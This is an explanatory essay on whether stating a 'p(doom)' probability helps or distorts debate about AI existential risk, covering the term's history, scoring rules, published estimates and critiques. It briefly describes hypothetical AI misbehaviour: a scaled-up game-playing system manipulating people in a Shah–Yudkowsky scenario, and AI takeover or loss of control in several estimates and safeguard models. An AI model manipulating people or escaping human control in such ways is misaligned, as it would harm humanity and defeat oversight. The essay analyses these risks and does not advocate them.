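# Does putting a number on AI doom distort the debate about AI risk?

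## What a p(doom) figure is and how the habit of giving one began

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting subjection to machines that people can no longer control. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have given such figures for years. Since 2023 chief executives, regulators and journalists have joined in, and people now also run surveys and forecasting tournaments and place bets on the question. People disagree about whether the habit has improved anyone's thinking, and some of its sharpest critics are themselves very worried about AI.

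### What "20%" means

Someone who says "my p(doom) is 20%" is reporting a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that the speaker does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of comparable cases. The figure is the probability that the catastrophe happens at all, even if somebody could have prevented it, and not the probability that it is already inevitable.

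Most probabilities people meet in ordinary life are based on counts. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. No such records exist for civilisations that have built superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

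A p(doom) is rarely the output of a model either. The LessWrong essay *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* doubts that anybody has a purely mathematical model for predicting doom; people combine one or more models with intuition. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, gave a figure of about 20% in July 2023. He based it partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The product of these is more than 25%, so some further consideration must have lowered his figure.

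The standard definition of a degree of belief, or credence, uses betting. If a ticket pays $1 when some event happens and nothing otherwise, a person's credence in the event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. A credence of 20% corresponds to a price of 20 cents, or odds of 4 to 1 against. The person must be willing to do either, because someone who would only buy at 20 cents may think the ticket is worth 60 cents.

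Even for ordinary events, the price people will pay for a bet or for insurance matches their beliefs only loosely. A homeowner who puts the chance of losing a $300,000 house to fire at 1 in 1,000 faces an expected loss of $300, but may willingly pay $500 to insure it. Someone who inferred the homeowner's credence from that premium would get 1 in 600. For doom the inference fails completely, because a bet that pays out only after the apocalypse is worth nothing to its holder. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* concludes that for financial purposes everyone's p(doom) is zero, whatever they believe.

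The essay instead defines p(doom) through a thought experiment. A genie offers to settle the fate of the world by spinning a wheel that comes up "lose" with probability *p* and "win" otherwise. A person can accept the spin or let history run its course. Nobody would accept at *p* = 1, and anyone who sees some danger ahead would accept at *p* = 0, so a person's choice switches at some value in between. That value is their p(doom). Someone with a p(doom) of 50% would accept a 49% chance of losing but refuse a 51% chance.

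The wheel more or less gives the number a meaning, but the crossover equals a person's credence only if a "win" is as good as a future without doom. If someone whose p(doom) is 20% values an ordinary doom-free future at nine-tenths of a guaranteed win, letting history take its course is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of that win to them. They should then accept a wheel with up to a 28% chance of losing. The larger problem is that people risk nothing by answering the genie, and the wheel gives no way to detect a bad number.

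### How forecasters get marked

Ordinary forecasts can be tested. If a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that does not show the forecaster was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen often. The test needs many forecasts, each with a resolution, which is the moment when the question gets a known answer. A forecaster has good calibration if it rains on about 70% of the days that got a 70% forecast, on about 20% of the days that got 20%, and so on.

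Calibration alone is a low bar. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster can say "30%" every single morning, be perfectly calibrated, and help nobody decide about an umbrella. So forecasters also use scores that reward telling the wet days from the dry ones. The most common is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way.

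Exaggeration does not pay under this score. Take a forecaster who really does believe that the chance of rain is 70%, and look at the score they should expect from three different announcements:

- Announcing 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Announcing 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.
- Announcing 100%: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

For a true credence *q* and an announced probability *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*, so reporting one's true credence always gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

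Now put doom in place of rain. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* notes that an unscrupulous forecaster could simply say 0 and would tend to top the leaderboard, because if the apocalypse comes the leaderboard goes with it. In Brier terms, the only score that anybody will ever write down is the one for survival, (*p* − 0)², or just *p*². That is smallest at zero whatever the forecaster believes. The rule is still proper on paper, for an imaginary scorekeeper who outlives the human race, but as an incentive for living forecasters it is broken. Extinction is also a single event, and one event cannot show whether anyone is calibrated. A forecaster who said 20% in a world that survives to the deadline gets 0.04, which is a fine score and tells us next to nothing. (Lasting disempowerment would at least leave people around to do the marking, though perhaps with other things on their minds.)

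### Where the term came from

People were estimating the risk of catastrophe long before the term p(doom) existed. Since 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used its Doomsday Clock to show how close the world is to disaster. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and two and a half in 2017, but these minutes don't correspond to probabilities. Scientific American's *Putting Odds on the Human Future* made roughly that complaint after the 2017 move and called for actual probabilities for threats from AI to asteroids. The astronomer Martin Rees had already given one in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, which put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at about even.

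The earliest known use of the term was partly a response to Rees's number. In May 2009 a programmer named Tim Tyler wondered in a comment on LessWrong "why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated". LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to better reasoning and fond of probability theory. Tyler suggested attention-seeking as one reason and gave Rees's 50% as an example. By "doom" he meant the end of the world from any cause, not just AI.

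By 2010 Tyler had turned to a narrower target, the Singularity Institute, a small charity that warned of extinction by AI and asked for donations to help prevent it. Tyler argued that the people who start such an organisation will be those with the highest estimates of p(doom), and that it will tend to promote a large value because its income depends on how high donors think p(doom) is. Tyler concluded that anyone who wanted the real figure should ask somebody else. Defenders of the institute replied that its staff could have earned far more elsewhere and that its published papers were careful.

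Tyler, who has the best documented claim to coining the term, thought that the number was inflated and that the people quoting it had a motive. Tyler's comments read more like an accusation than a joke, though accounts of the term often call it an in-joke. Cosmos Institute, for example, says it began as one in rationalist circles at the end of the 2000s.

Those people were giving numbers without using the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's founder, wrote in an argument with the novelist Greg Egan that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were "easily larger than 10%". He added that a good argument for a figure below 1% would be reason to work on other risks instead. In a LessWrong interview of May 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a range of 5% to 50%, which still appears in lists of current estimates. The most carefully presented figure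 came from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He put the total for all risks at 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half of it.

The term does not appear in the known public record between Tyler's comments and November 2021. By then the Singularity Institute, which Tyler had accused of inflating p(doom), had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was hosting long online conversations between Yudkowsky and less pessimistic researchers. In one of these, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky discuss an imagined disaster in which a scaled-up game-playing system starts to manipulate the people around it. On 6 November Shah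 remarked that the programmers' reaction to this early warning sign was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that how they reacted might change one's overall estimate. He gave no figure, and Yudkowsky carried on with the scenario without asking what the expression meant. That suggests it was already in use privately, though Shah may have coined it afresh.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within months Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and reporters had discovered that people in the field were putting a number on the danger. In July ABC News in Australia said p(doom) had started as a dark in-joke, and Fast Company published a guide to calculating one's own score. On 6 December Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* described it as a grim new metric that Silicon Valley was confronting. A day later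 Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the "new term" to a general audience as a score out of 100, on which 80 makes a person a "doomer" and 5 means a 5% chance. The writer then gave a personal p(doom) of "maybe 0.05", which would be 1 in 2,000 on that scale but 1 in 20 if read as a probability.

Meanwhile, the term had become small talk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who could not work out where it came from, described a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). When a resignation at the AI company Anthropic set off a public row over extinction odds in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people.

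### The range of figures

Publicly stated p(doom) figures now range from 0%, given by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.9% or higher within a hundred years, given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. The six figures below show how much the conditions attached to them vary.

| Who | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity, which LeCun rated less likely than an asteroid doing so |
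| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Yoshua Bengio, machine-learning researcher | about 20% | July 2023 | AI that "turns out catastrophic" |
| Scott Aaronson, theoretical computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | Any scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role; the value depends on the definition of doom |
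| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | about 50% | April–May 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | October 2026 | Doom on the condition that someone creates superintelligence |

The figures in the second column don't all cover the same period, so they can't be used to rank these people by how frightened they are. Hubinger's figure looks like Ord's 1 in 10, but it covers a decade rather than a century. Spread evenly over the years, Ord's comes to about 0.1% a year and Hubinger's to at least 1%. Ten decades in a row at Hubinger's level of risk would give a chance of catastrophe of about 65%.

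Irving's 50% is a conditional probability, the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence. Someone who agreed with it but saw only a 40% chance that anyone would build superintelligence would put the probability of doom by that route at 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which is Bengio's number. Christiano's reported figures are consistent with each other because they cover different outcomes. *Business Insider* reported 10% to 20%, which was his estimate for an AI takeover that kills most humans. Other outlets reported 50%, which was his estimate for every way of ruining the future, with or without a takeover.

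Some of the most quoted figures come with little explanation of what they mean. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton has given two figures at once, depending on how much weight his colleagues' opinions should get. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a *List of p(doom) values*, which warns that the people on it use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Critics of the term regard this as its central fault. The only entry on the list that anyone could check is for ten pulls of the trigger at Russian roulette, which comes to about 84% with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull.

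### The dispute over the practice

Opinion on p(doom) figures falls into three camps. The first holds that people who think AI might end in catastrophe should state a number, because words like "serious" and "unlikely" let them avoid saying what they believe, so no one can hold them to it. The second would stop using probabilities because, without a track record, a tested model or an accepted theory, the number is only a guess made to look rigorous. The third would keep probabilities but replace "doom" with a defined event, a deadline and a stated condition, such as what governments do in the meantime.

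The two critical views are about as old as the term. In one exchange with Tyler about the Singularity Institute, a participant argued that humanity was too ignorant and irrational to reach a stable probability for questions this large. Another comment in the thread was that comparing people's estimates of success would be pointless until they meant the same thing by "success".

Much of the dispute since then has been about five questions on which there is now some evidence. When a survey asks experts for a probability of catastrophe, does it measure a belief they already held, or one that the wording helped create? Do forecasting tournaments, which offer rewards and have participants argue with each other, make the numbers more accurate, or at least bring them closer together? Can bets hold people accountable for predicting a catastrophe that would prevent any payout? How far do people use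 a p(doom) to show which group they belong to and how seriously they take the danger? And does hearing or giving a number lead people to act on the risk, or only to watch it?

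## The case for stating a number

The case for stating a number begins with a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia in 1951. That March, an American intelligence estimate warned that an attack on the country by the Soviet Union's satellites was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent replied that they were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had in mind. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that one had been thinking of 20%, another of 80%, and the rest of figures in between.

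A vague phrase may also have contributed to the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. America's Joint Chiefs of Staff had privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

### Words that cannot turn out wrong

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied phrases to odds. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. The first draft had eleven grades, but Kent decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and cut them to five. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought even this gave language a bogus precision. Kent suspected that people liked vague phrases because they seem to convey a definite meaning while freeing the writer from responsibility.

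The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent much of his career scoring expert predictions, describes pundits in *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015) as skilled at seeming to take a risk without taking one. They describe a vivid scenario but don't say how likely it is, by when it should happen or under what conditions. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock lists the ranges of probability that people attach to common phrases, which show how much room for interpretation this leaves.

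| Phrase | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|
| "some chance" | 5% to 42% |
| "it could happen" | 2% to 56% |
| "risky" | 11% to 83% |
| "distinct possibility" | 21% to 84% |
| "real possibility" | 22% to 89% |
| "probable" | 55% to 90% |
| "slam dunk" | 95% to 100% |

Words for probability remain ambiguous even when institutions define them. "Likely" means 60% to 90% on NATO's scale and 66% to 100% on that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. British intelligence uses "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40% to 50%. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that more than 5,000 people took an online quiz on such phrases and disagreed most about that one.

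A number removes this ambiguity, but it does not by itself make anyone accountable. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two excuses that forecasters use after a miss: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 60%" without giving a date can use either excuse. Tetlock's remedy is to attach a probability to a well-defined outcome within a well-defined period, but a bare p(doom) gives only the probability.

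Kent also made an exception for important things whose odds nobody can estimate, and reserved the word "possible", with no adjective, for them. His example of a hopeless request was a customer asking how many long-range missiles China would have in mid-1970, about six years ahead. A sceptic about AI forecasts could apply the same exception to P(doom) figures, which often cover a century.

### What rounding costs

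At least for ordinary political events, researchers can test whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry any information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

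The researchers rounded the forecasts to match the vocabulary of intelligence reports, then scored them again. A phrase such as "we judge" means only that something is more likely than not, so it divides probabilities into two bands. Every forecast in the lower band became 25% and every forecast in the upper one 75%. A forecast of 4%, for example, would become 25%, and if the event did not happen, its Brier score would worsen from 0.0016 to 0.0625.

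On average, forecasters' scores got 31% worse with two bands, 12% worse with three and about 2% worse with seven equal ones. The scores of superforecasters, the top 2% of performers, got 562% worse with two bands and 40% worse with seven, partly because their original errors were so small. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven bands, the number Kent had started with and abandoned.

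This is good evidence that numerical forecasts about world politics carry information, but weaker evidence about forecasts of doom. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that the data cannot describe forecasts over several years. The results were also mixed for very low and very high probabilities. When the researchers replaced every forecast below about 14% with the midpoint of that range, the whole group's score got worse on average but slightly better on the median question. Many published p(doom) figures fall in that range, and the study does not show that ordinary people can tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 12% one.

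Giving a number can also make the speaker's judgment worse. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports experiments with 407 national security professionals and about 3,000 members of the public. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more eager to gather information, contrary to the common fear that numbers make decision makers reckless by making guesses look scientific. But people who had to produce the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were already poor forecasters. An audience may therefore benefit from hearing a p(doom) even if producing it makes an untrained speaker more overconfident.

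### The guess inside every policy

People who refuse to give a probability still have to decide what to do. Katja Grace, who leads a large recurring survey of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey that policy decisions are implicitly big bets on guesses about the future. A government that rushes a technology has guessed that the benefits outweigh the harms, and one that regulates it carefully has made a different guess. Grace would use a trustworthy model if one existed, but without one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge.

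Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar argument in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says participants in congressional hearings on AI take for granted that the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely state the belief they are starting from. Karger wants a reference set of probabilities, so that people can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the experts in the report and explain why. His model is the surveys of professional forecasters that American economists have run since the 1960s, which show how expectations about inflation change.

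His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, says that when somebody calls the risk from AI "high", she wonders whether they mean 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%. She adds that the figure she really thinks of is 80%.

Grace and Karger argue convincingly that keeping quiet about a probability doesn't stop anyone from relying on one, and that a hidden guess is harder to correct. The comparison with inflation is generous, though, because actual inflation is eventually measured, which shows whose forecasts were accurate. Neither of them defends a headline figure on its own. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions before asking anyone for a forecast, and gave participants about three pages on what counted as an AI catastrophe. Karger accepts that policymakers have trouble relying on a "black box number" and want to see the mechanisms behind it. Grace says people should treat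 her survey's results as rough estimates, and that the right response is often more analysis rather than action on the exact figures.

### When the size of the number matters

How rough can an estimate be and still help? Friedman and colleagues point out that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to exceed the costs. For a policy that prevents a catastrophe, this belief comes down to a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, *L* the loss if it happens and *c* the cost of the policy. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so the policy is worth its cost when

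*p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a policy that prevents it costs 1 unit. The policy is worth adopting if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% expects to lose 0.1 units by doing nothing, so they should reject the policy. Someone who puts it at 10% expects to lose 10 units, so they should adopt it. Two people who put the risk at 30% and 70% should also both adopt it, even if they can't agree on which figure is right.

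A participant in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on LessWrong, states their p(doom) to strangers only as above 1%, and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing would not take off.

The threshold depends on how much the policy sacrifices, however. If it sacrifices only 0.05 units, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and even the person at 0.1% should support it. That person should also support the original policy if they count all the generations that would never be born, which makes the loss a hundred times larger. In these cases 0.1% and 10% lead to the same choice.

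The difference between 30% and 70% can matter again when a policy is expensive relative to the risk it removes. If a policy removes only a fraction *r* of the risk, the threshold becomes *c* / (*r* × *L*). If the policy that costs 1 unit removes only 2% of the risk, the threshold rises to 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 30% would expect the policy to save 0.6 units, which is less than it costs, while someone at 70% would expect it to save 1.4 units and would find it worth having.

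The rule is the best argument for rough numbers, because it shows that being wrong by a factor of two often does no harm. But applying it requires the probability of catastrophe *without* the policy and an estimate of how much the policy would reduce it, and a p(doom) usually gives neither. Someone might say 5% because they are confident that governments will step in, but think the risk would otherwise be 40%. Putting that 5% into the formula would understate the value of the intervention they were counting on.

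### One bit from a debate

Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates* and regularly asks guests for their p(doom), thinks the question yields perhaps one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He says he would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of a conversation if everyone's figure lay between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of his guests either dispute the idea of such a probability or give a figure like 0.1%. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the 10–90% range, learning whether a given guest does so provides 0.92 bits, so his estimate is about right. He considers this bit important because guests' views on policy often follow from it.

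Shapira's example is *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a Doom Debates episode on whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for such a ban, put the probability of doom above 90%. Ball, a policy analyst who opposes a ban, put it below 0.1%. Shapira thinks the debate became much clearer once both had given numbers, and that the gap explains most of their disagreement about policy.

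The transcript that Shapira published with *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* supports the first half of this better than the second. Within a minute, the numbers led to the question of whether AI companies would notice a danger in time, which is a crux because its answer could change somebody's mind. Ball said he expected companies to call the government if a model looked capable of overthrowing it. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released that drug either, had they known what it did.

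But the two figures were for different outcomes. Ball's, "0.01% or something like that", was for AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people. He found other bad outcomes far more plausible. Tegmark's, over 90%, was for losing control, whether or not people died, if companies could go on to launch superintelligence without regulation. He later stressed that condition and said he was quite optimistic because he expected governments to prevent such a race. A listener who noted only the figure of over 90% would have wrongly concluded that Tegmark thought humanity was almost certainly doomed.

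They also disagreed about how much harm regulation would do, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Ball's own worst fear was tyranny, and he thought that many regulatory regimes, including licensing, would make it more likely. He said he would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry about the results. He worried more about a board of interest groups that might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Under the threshold rule, Ball had a tiny *p* and a large *c*, and either could have been enough to put him against the ban.

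Shapira's question is still a useful opening, provided that the host asks a follow-up. A gap between 0.01% and 90% is so wide that some of it would probably remain under any sensible change of definition.

### Alarm that otherwise goes unsaid

Some people who dislike the term p(doom) still find it useful for learning what a researcher believes. Many AI safety researchers are cheerful and talk about their technical work. They seldom mention the danger, because they have done so many times before and don't want to sound like propagandists. A visitor could easily take them for optimists, though some of them think AI will probably kill everyone. Asking them for a number usually reveals this, even if they first complain about the question. Asking how serious the risk is reveals less, since they will say "high", as a climate scientist would about climate change.

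Grace makes this point about the profession as a whole. People had often said that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. Her surveys contradicted this, with median answers of at least 5%. Even if the figures were inaccurate, they were enough to show that the worry existed.

One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion is to drop the number and ask people whether they expect AI to kill everyone within the next few decades. This question helpfully specifies an event and a deadline, but someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 45% can both honestly answer "probably not". Kent noticed the same problem in intelligence reports. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will sound much more dismissive than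 intended.

A number can reveal alarm that a plain answer would hide, though it need not be a single figure for "doom". The LessWrong post recommends a range, such as "somewhere between 10% and 40%", for people without a well-calibrated belief to report. One of the firmest defenders of numbers in the discussion says it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. But that estimate is for a specific event, and the same person finds it more valuable in practice to estimate the probability of a bad outcome given how misaligned AI systems turn out to be and what people do to reduce the risk.

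## The case against using probability at all

People who argue for stating a number assume there is something to base it on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of AI catastrophe have no such basis. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence, and they think readers should do the same with a p(doom).

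Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments using such forecasts, but not to researchers making them or companies using them. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and people cite p(doom) figures in support of burdensome policies, such as restricting the open release of AI models. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI: counting past cases, calculating from a theory, and asking for trust in a subjective judgment.

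### No past cases to count

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. No class is uniquely correct. The insurer could use drivers from the same city or of the same age, and its estimates might differ by about 20%, which it can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. A Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 because no country had left, but Tetlock points out that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

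Narayanan and Kapoor accept that comparison with past events can work for forecasting politics, but they think it is a much weaker guide to extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing AI extinction to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. That is a little too strong, since many animal species died out after encountering humans, a more intelligent species. But nobody knows how closely those extinctions resemble the AI case, and a forecaster's estimate depends largely on which comparison they choose.

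Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone assigning a probability to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is, even if the number is only a personal belief. Human extinction caused by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability.

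In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities can be useful even for events like these. Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, which in December 2021 asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's estimate was 34% on 15 December and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published a piece headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that one-off events can be forecast. But there had been many earlier invasions, and the forecasters could follow troop movements and had an answer within eleven weeks.

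### No tested theory to calculate from

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and everything about the search is predictable except which bust contains it.

Among existential risks, asteroid impact comes closest to having a probability based on observed frequencies. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk of extinction by asteroid in the next century at 1 in a million. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), a data scientist's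 critique of Ord's figures, contrasts this with the 1 in 300 million that Jean-Marc Salotti calculated from the history of impacts on the Moon. The two estimates differ by a factor of 300, but researchers can go back to the lunar record to find out why.

AI has no such record. Some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. That amount is hard to measure, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the machine. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that AI also lacks a baseline for estimating risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product that people will buy.

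Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how far a model's result can move without any new knowledge of the world. The model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, has four safeguards, any one of which would save humanity:

- AI hits a technical limit before it becomes extremely powerful.
- People ban research into extremely powerful AI.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
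- People can reliably detect and disable AI that has the wrong goals.

Someone with no information might give each of four safeguards a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The probability of doom is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Treating these as one extra safeguard with a 50% chance of working halves the probability of doom to about 3.1%. Treating them as four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance, lowers it to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. Other refinements raise it. The best tool for detecting dangerous AI may be another AI, which is no help if nobody can give AI the right goals. If half the chance of successful detection depends on such help, detection has only a 25% chance of working once the third safeguard has failed, and the probability of doom becomes 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%.

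So a person who knows nothing can arrive at 0.4% or 9.4% depending on how they divide up the possibilities. Nobody seriously forecasts 50% for every safeguard. Evidence about the four named safeguards could narrow the range, but it could not do so for safeguards that nobody has thought of. Grossi concludes that the most anyone can give is a probability that depends on a stated assumption about those unknown safeguards.

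The safeguards can also interfere with each other. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads governments to cut off funding for AI research. If somebody builds a very powerful system anyway, the people trying to control it will be using outdated methods, so a failed ban could leave humanity worse off than if governments had never tried one.

### No way to mark the guesses

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgment to rely on, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons that forecasters gave in a large tournament on existential risk and found the sort of speculation anyone might come up with. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. Some forecasters openly say that their estimates are tentative. In *p(doom)*,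 Marcus praises Katja Grace for telling an audience that her estimate that morning had been 19%, but that they shouldn't listen to it very much because she might change it the next day.

Forecasters who cannot explain a judgment might still justify it by their record, but for rare events the record must be long. Suppose a forecaster says that a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each time some situation arises. If that is right, the chance that *n* comparable situations all pass without a disaster is 0.99ⁿ. This is still 37% for 100 situations, so 100 without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the forecast is far too high. The chance drops below 5% only after 299. Ruling out a true rate of 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 comparable forecasts with no disaster.

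Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. If none of *n* patients has it, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this shortcut, the "rule of 3", which regulators require, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula. The limit is 1% for a trial with 300 patients and 0.1% for one with 3,000, but nobody can run such a trial for AI doom.

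A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to justify a forecast of AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone with an excellent record on elections predicted an alien landing, they would not believe in the aliens. They add that a good record can hide large errors about small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them accurately. The other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two forecast different events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the accurate forecaster would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the number falls to a hundred million.

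So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, so luck on the other 99 hides the difference. But much of the number is due to the design of the test. If both forecast the same events, their luck on those 99 would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Checking only the second forecaster's 1% forecasts would take a few thousand, or about 300 if the true risks were all one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call the error "simply empirically undetectable". People can detect it where they can collect hundreds of comparable cases, which they cannot do for extinction.

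They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean towards the high end. They explain in a footnote that such a forecaster should report the mean of the range, so someone torn equally between 0.01% and 10% should say about 5%. Reporting the mean need not exaggerate the risk, since it is also the right figure for deciding whether a policy is worth its cost, because the expected loss depends on the average probability.

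Policymakers may not know how to interpret a probability of AI doom. Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for figures about a thousand times lower. They think everyone might as well skip the numbers, because experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers then turn those back into vague fears.

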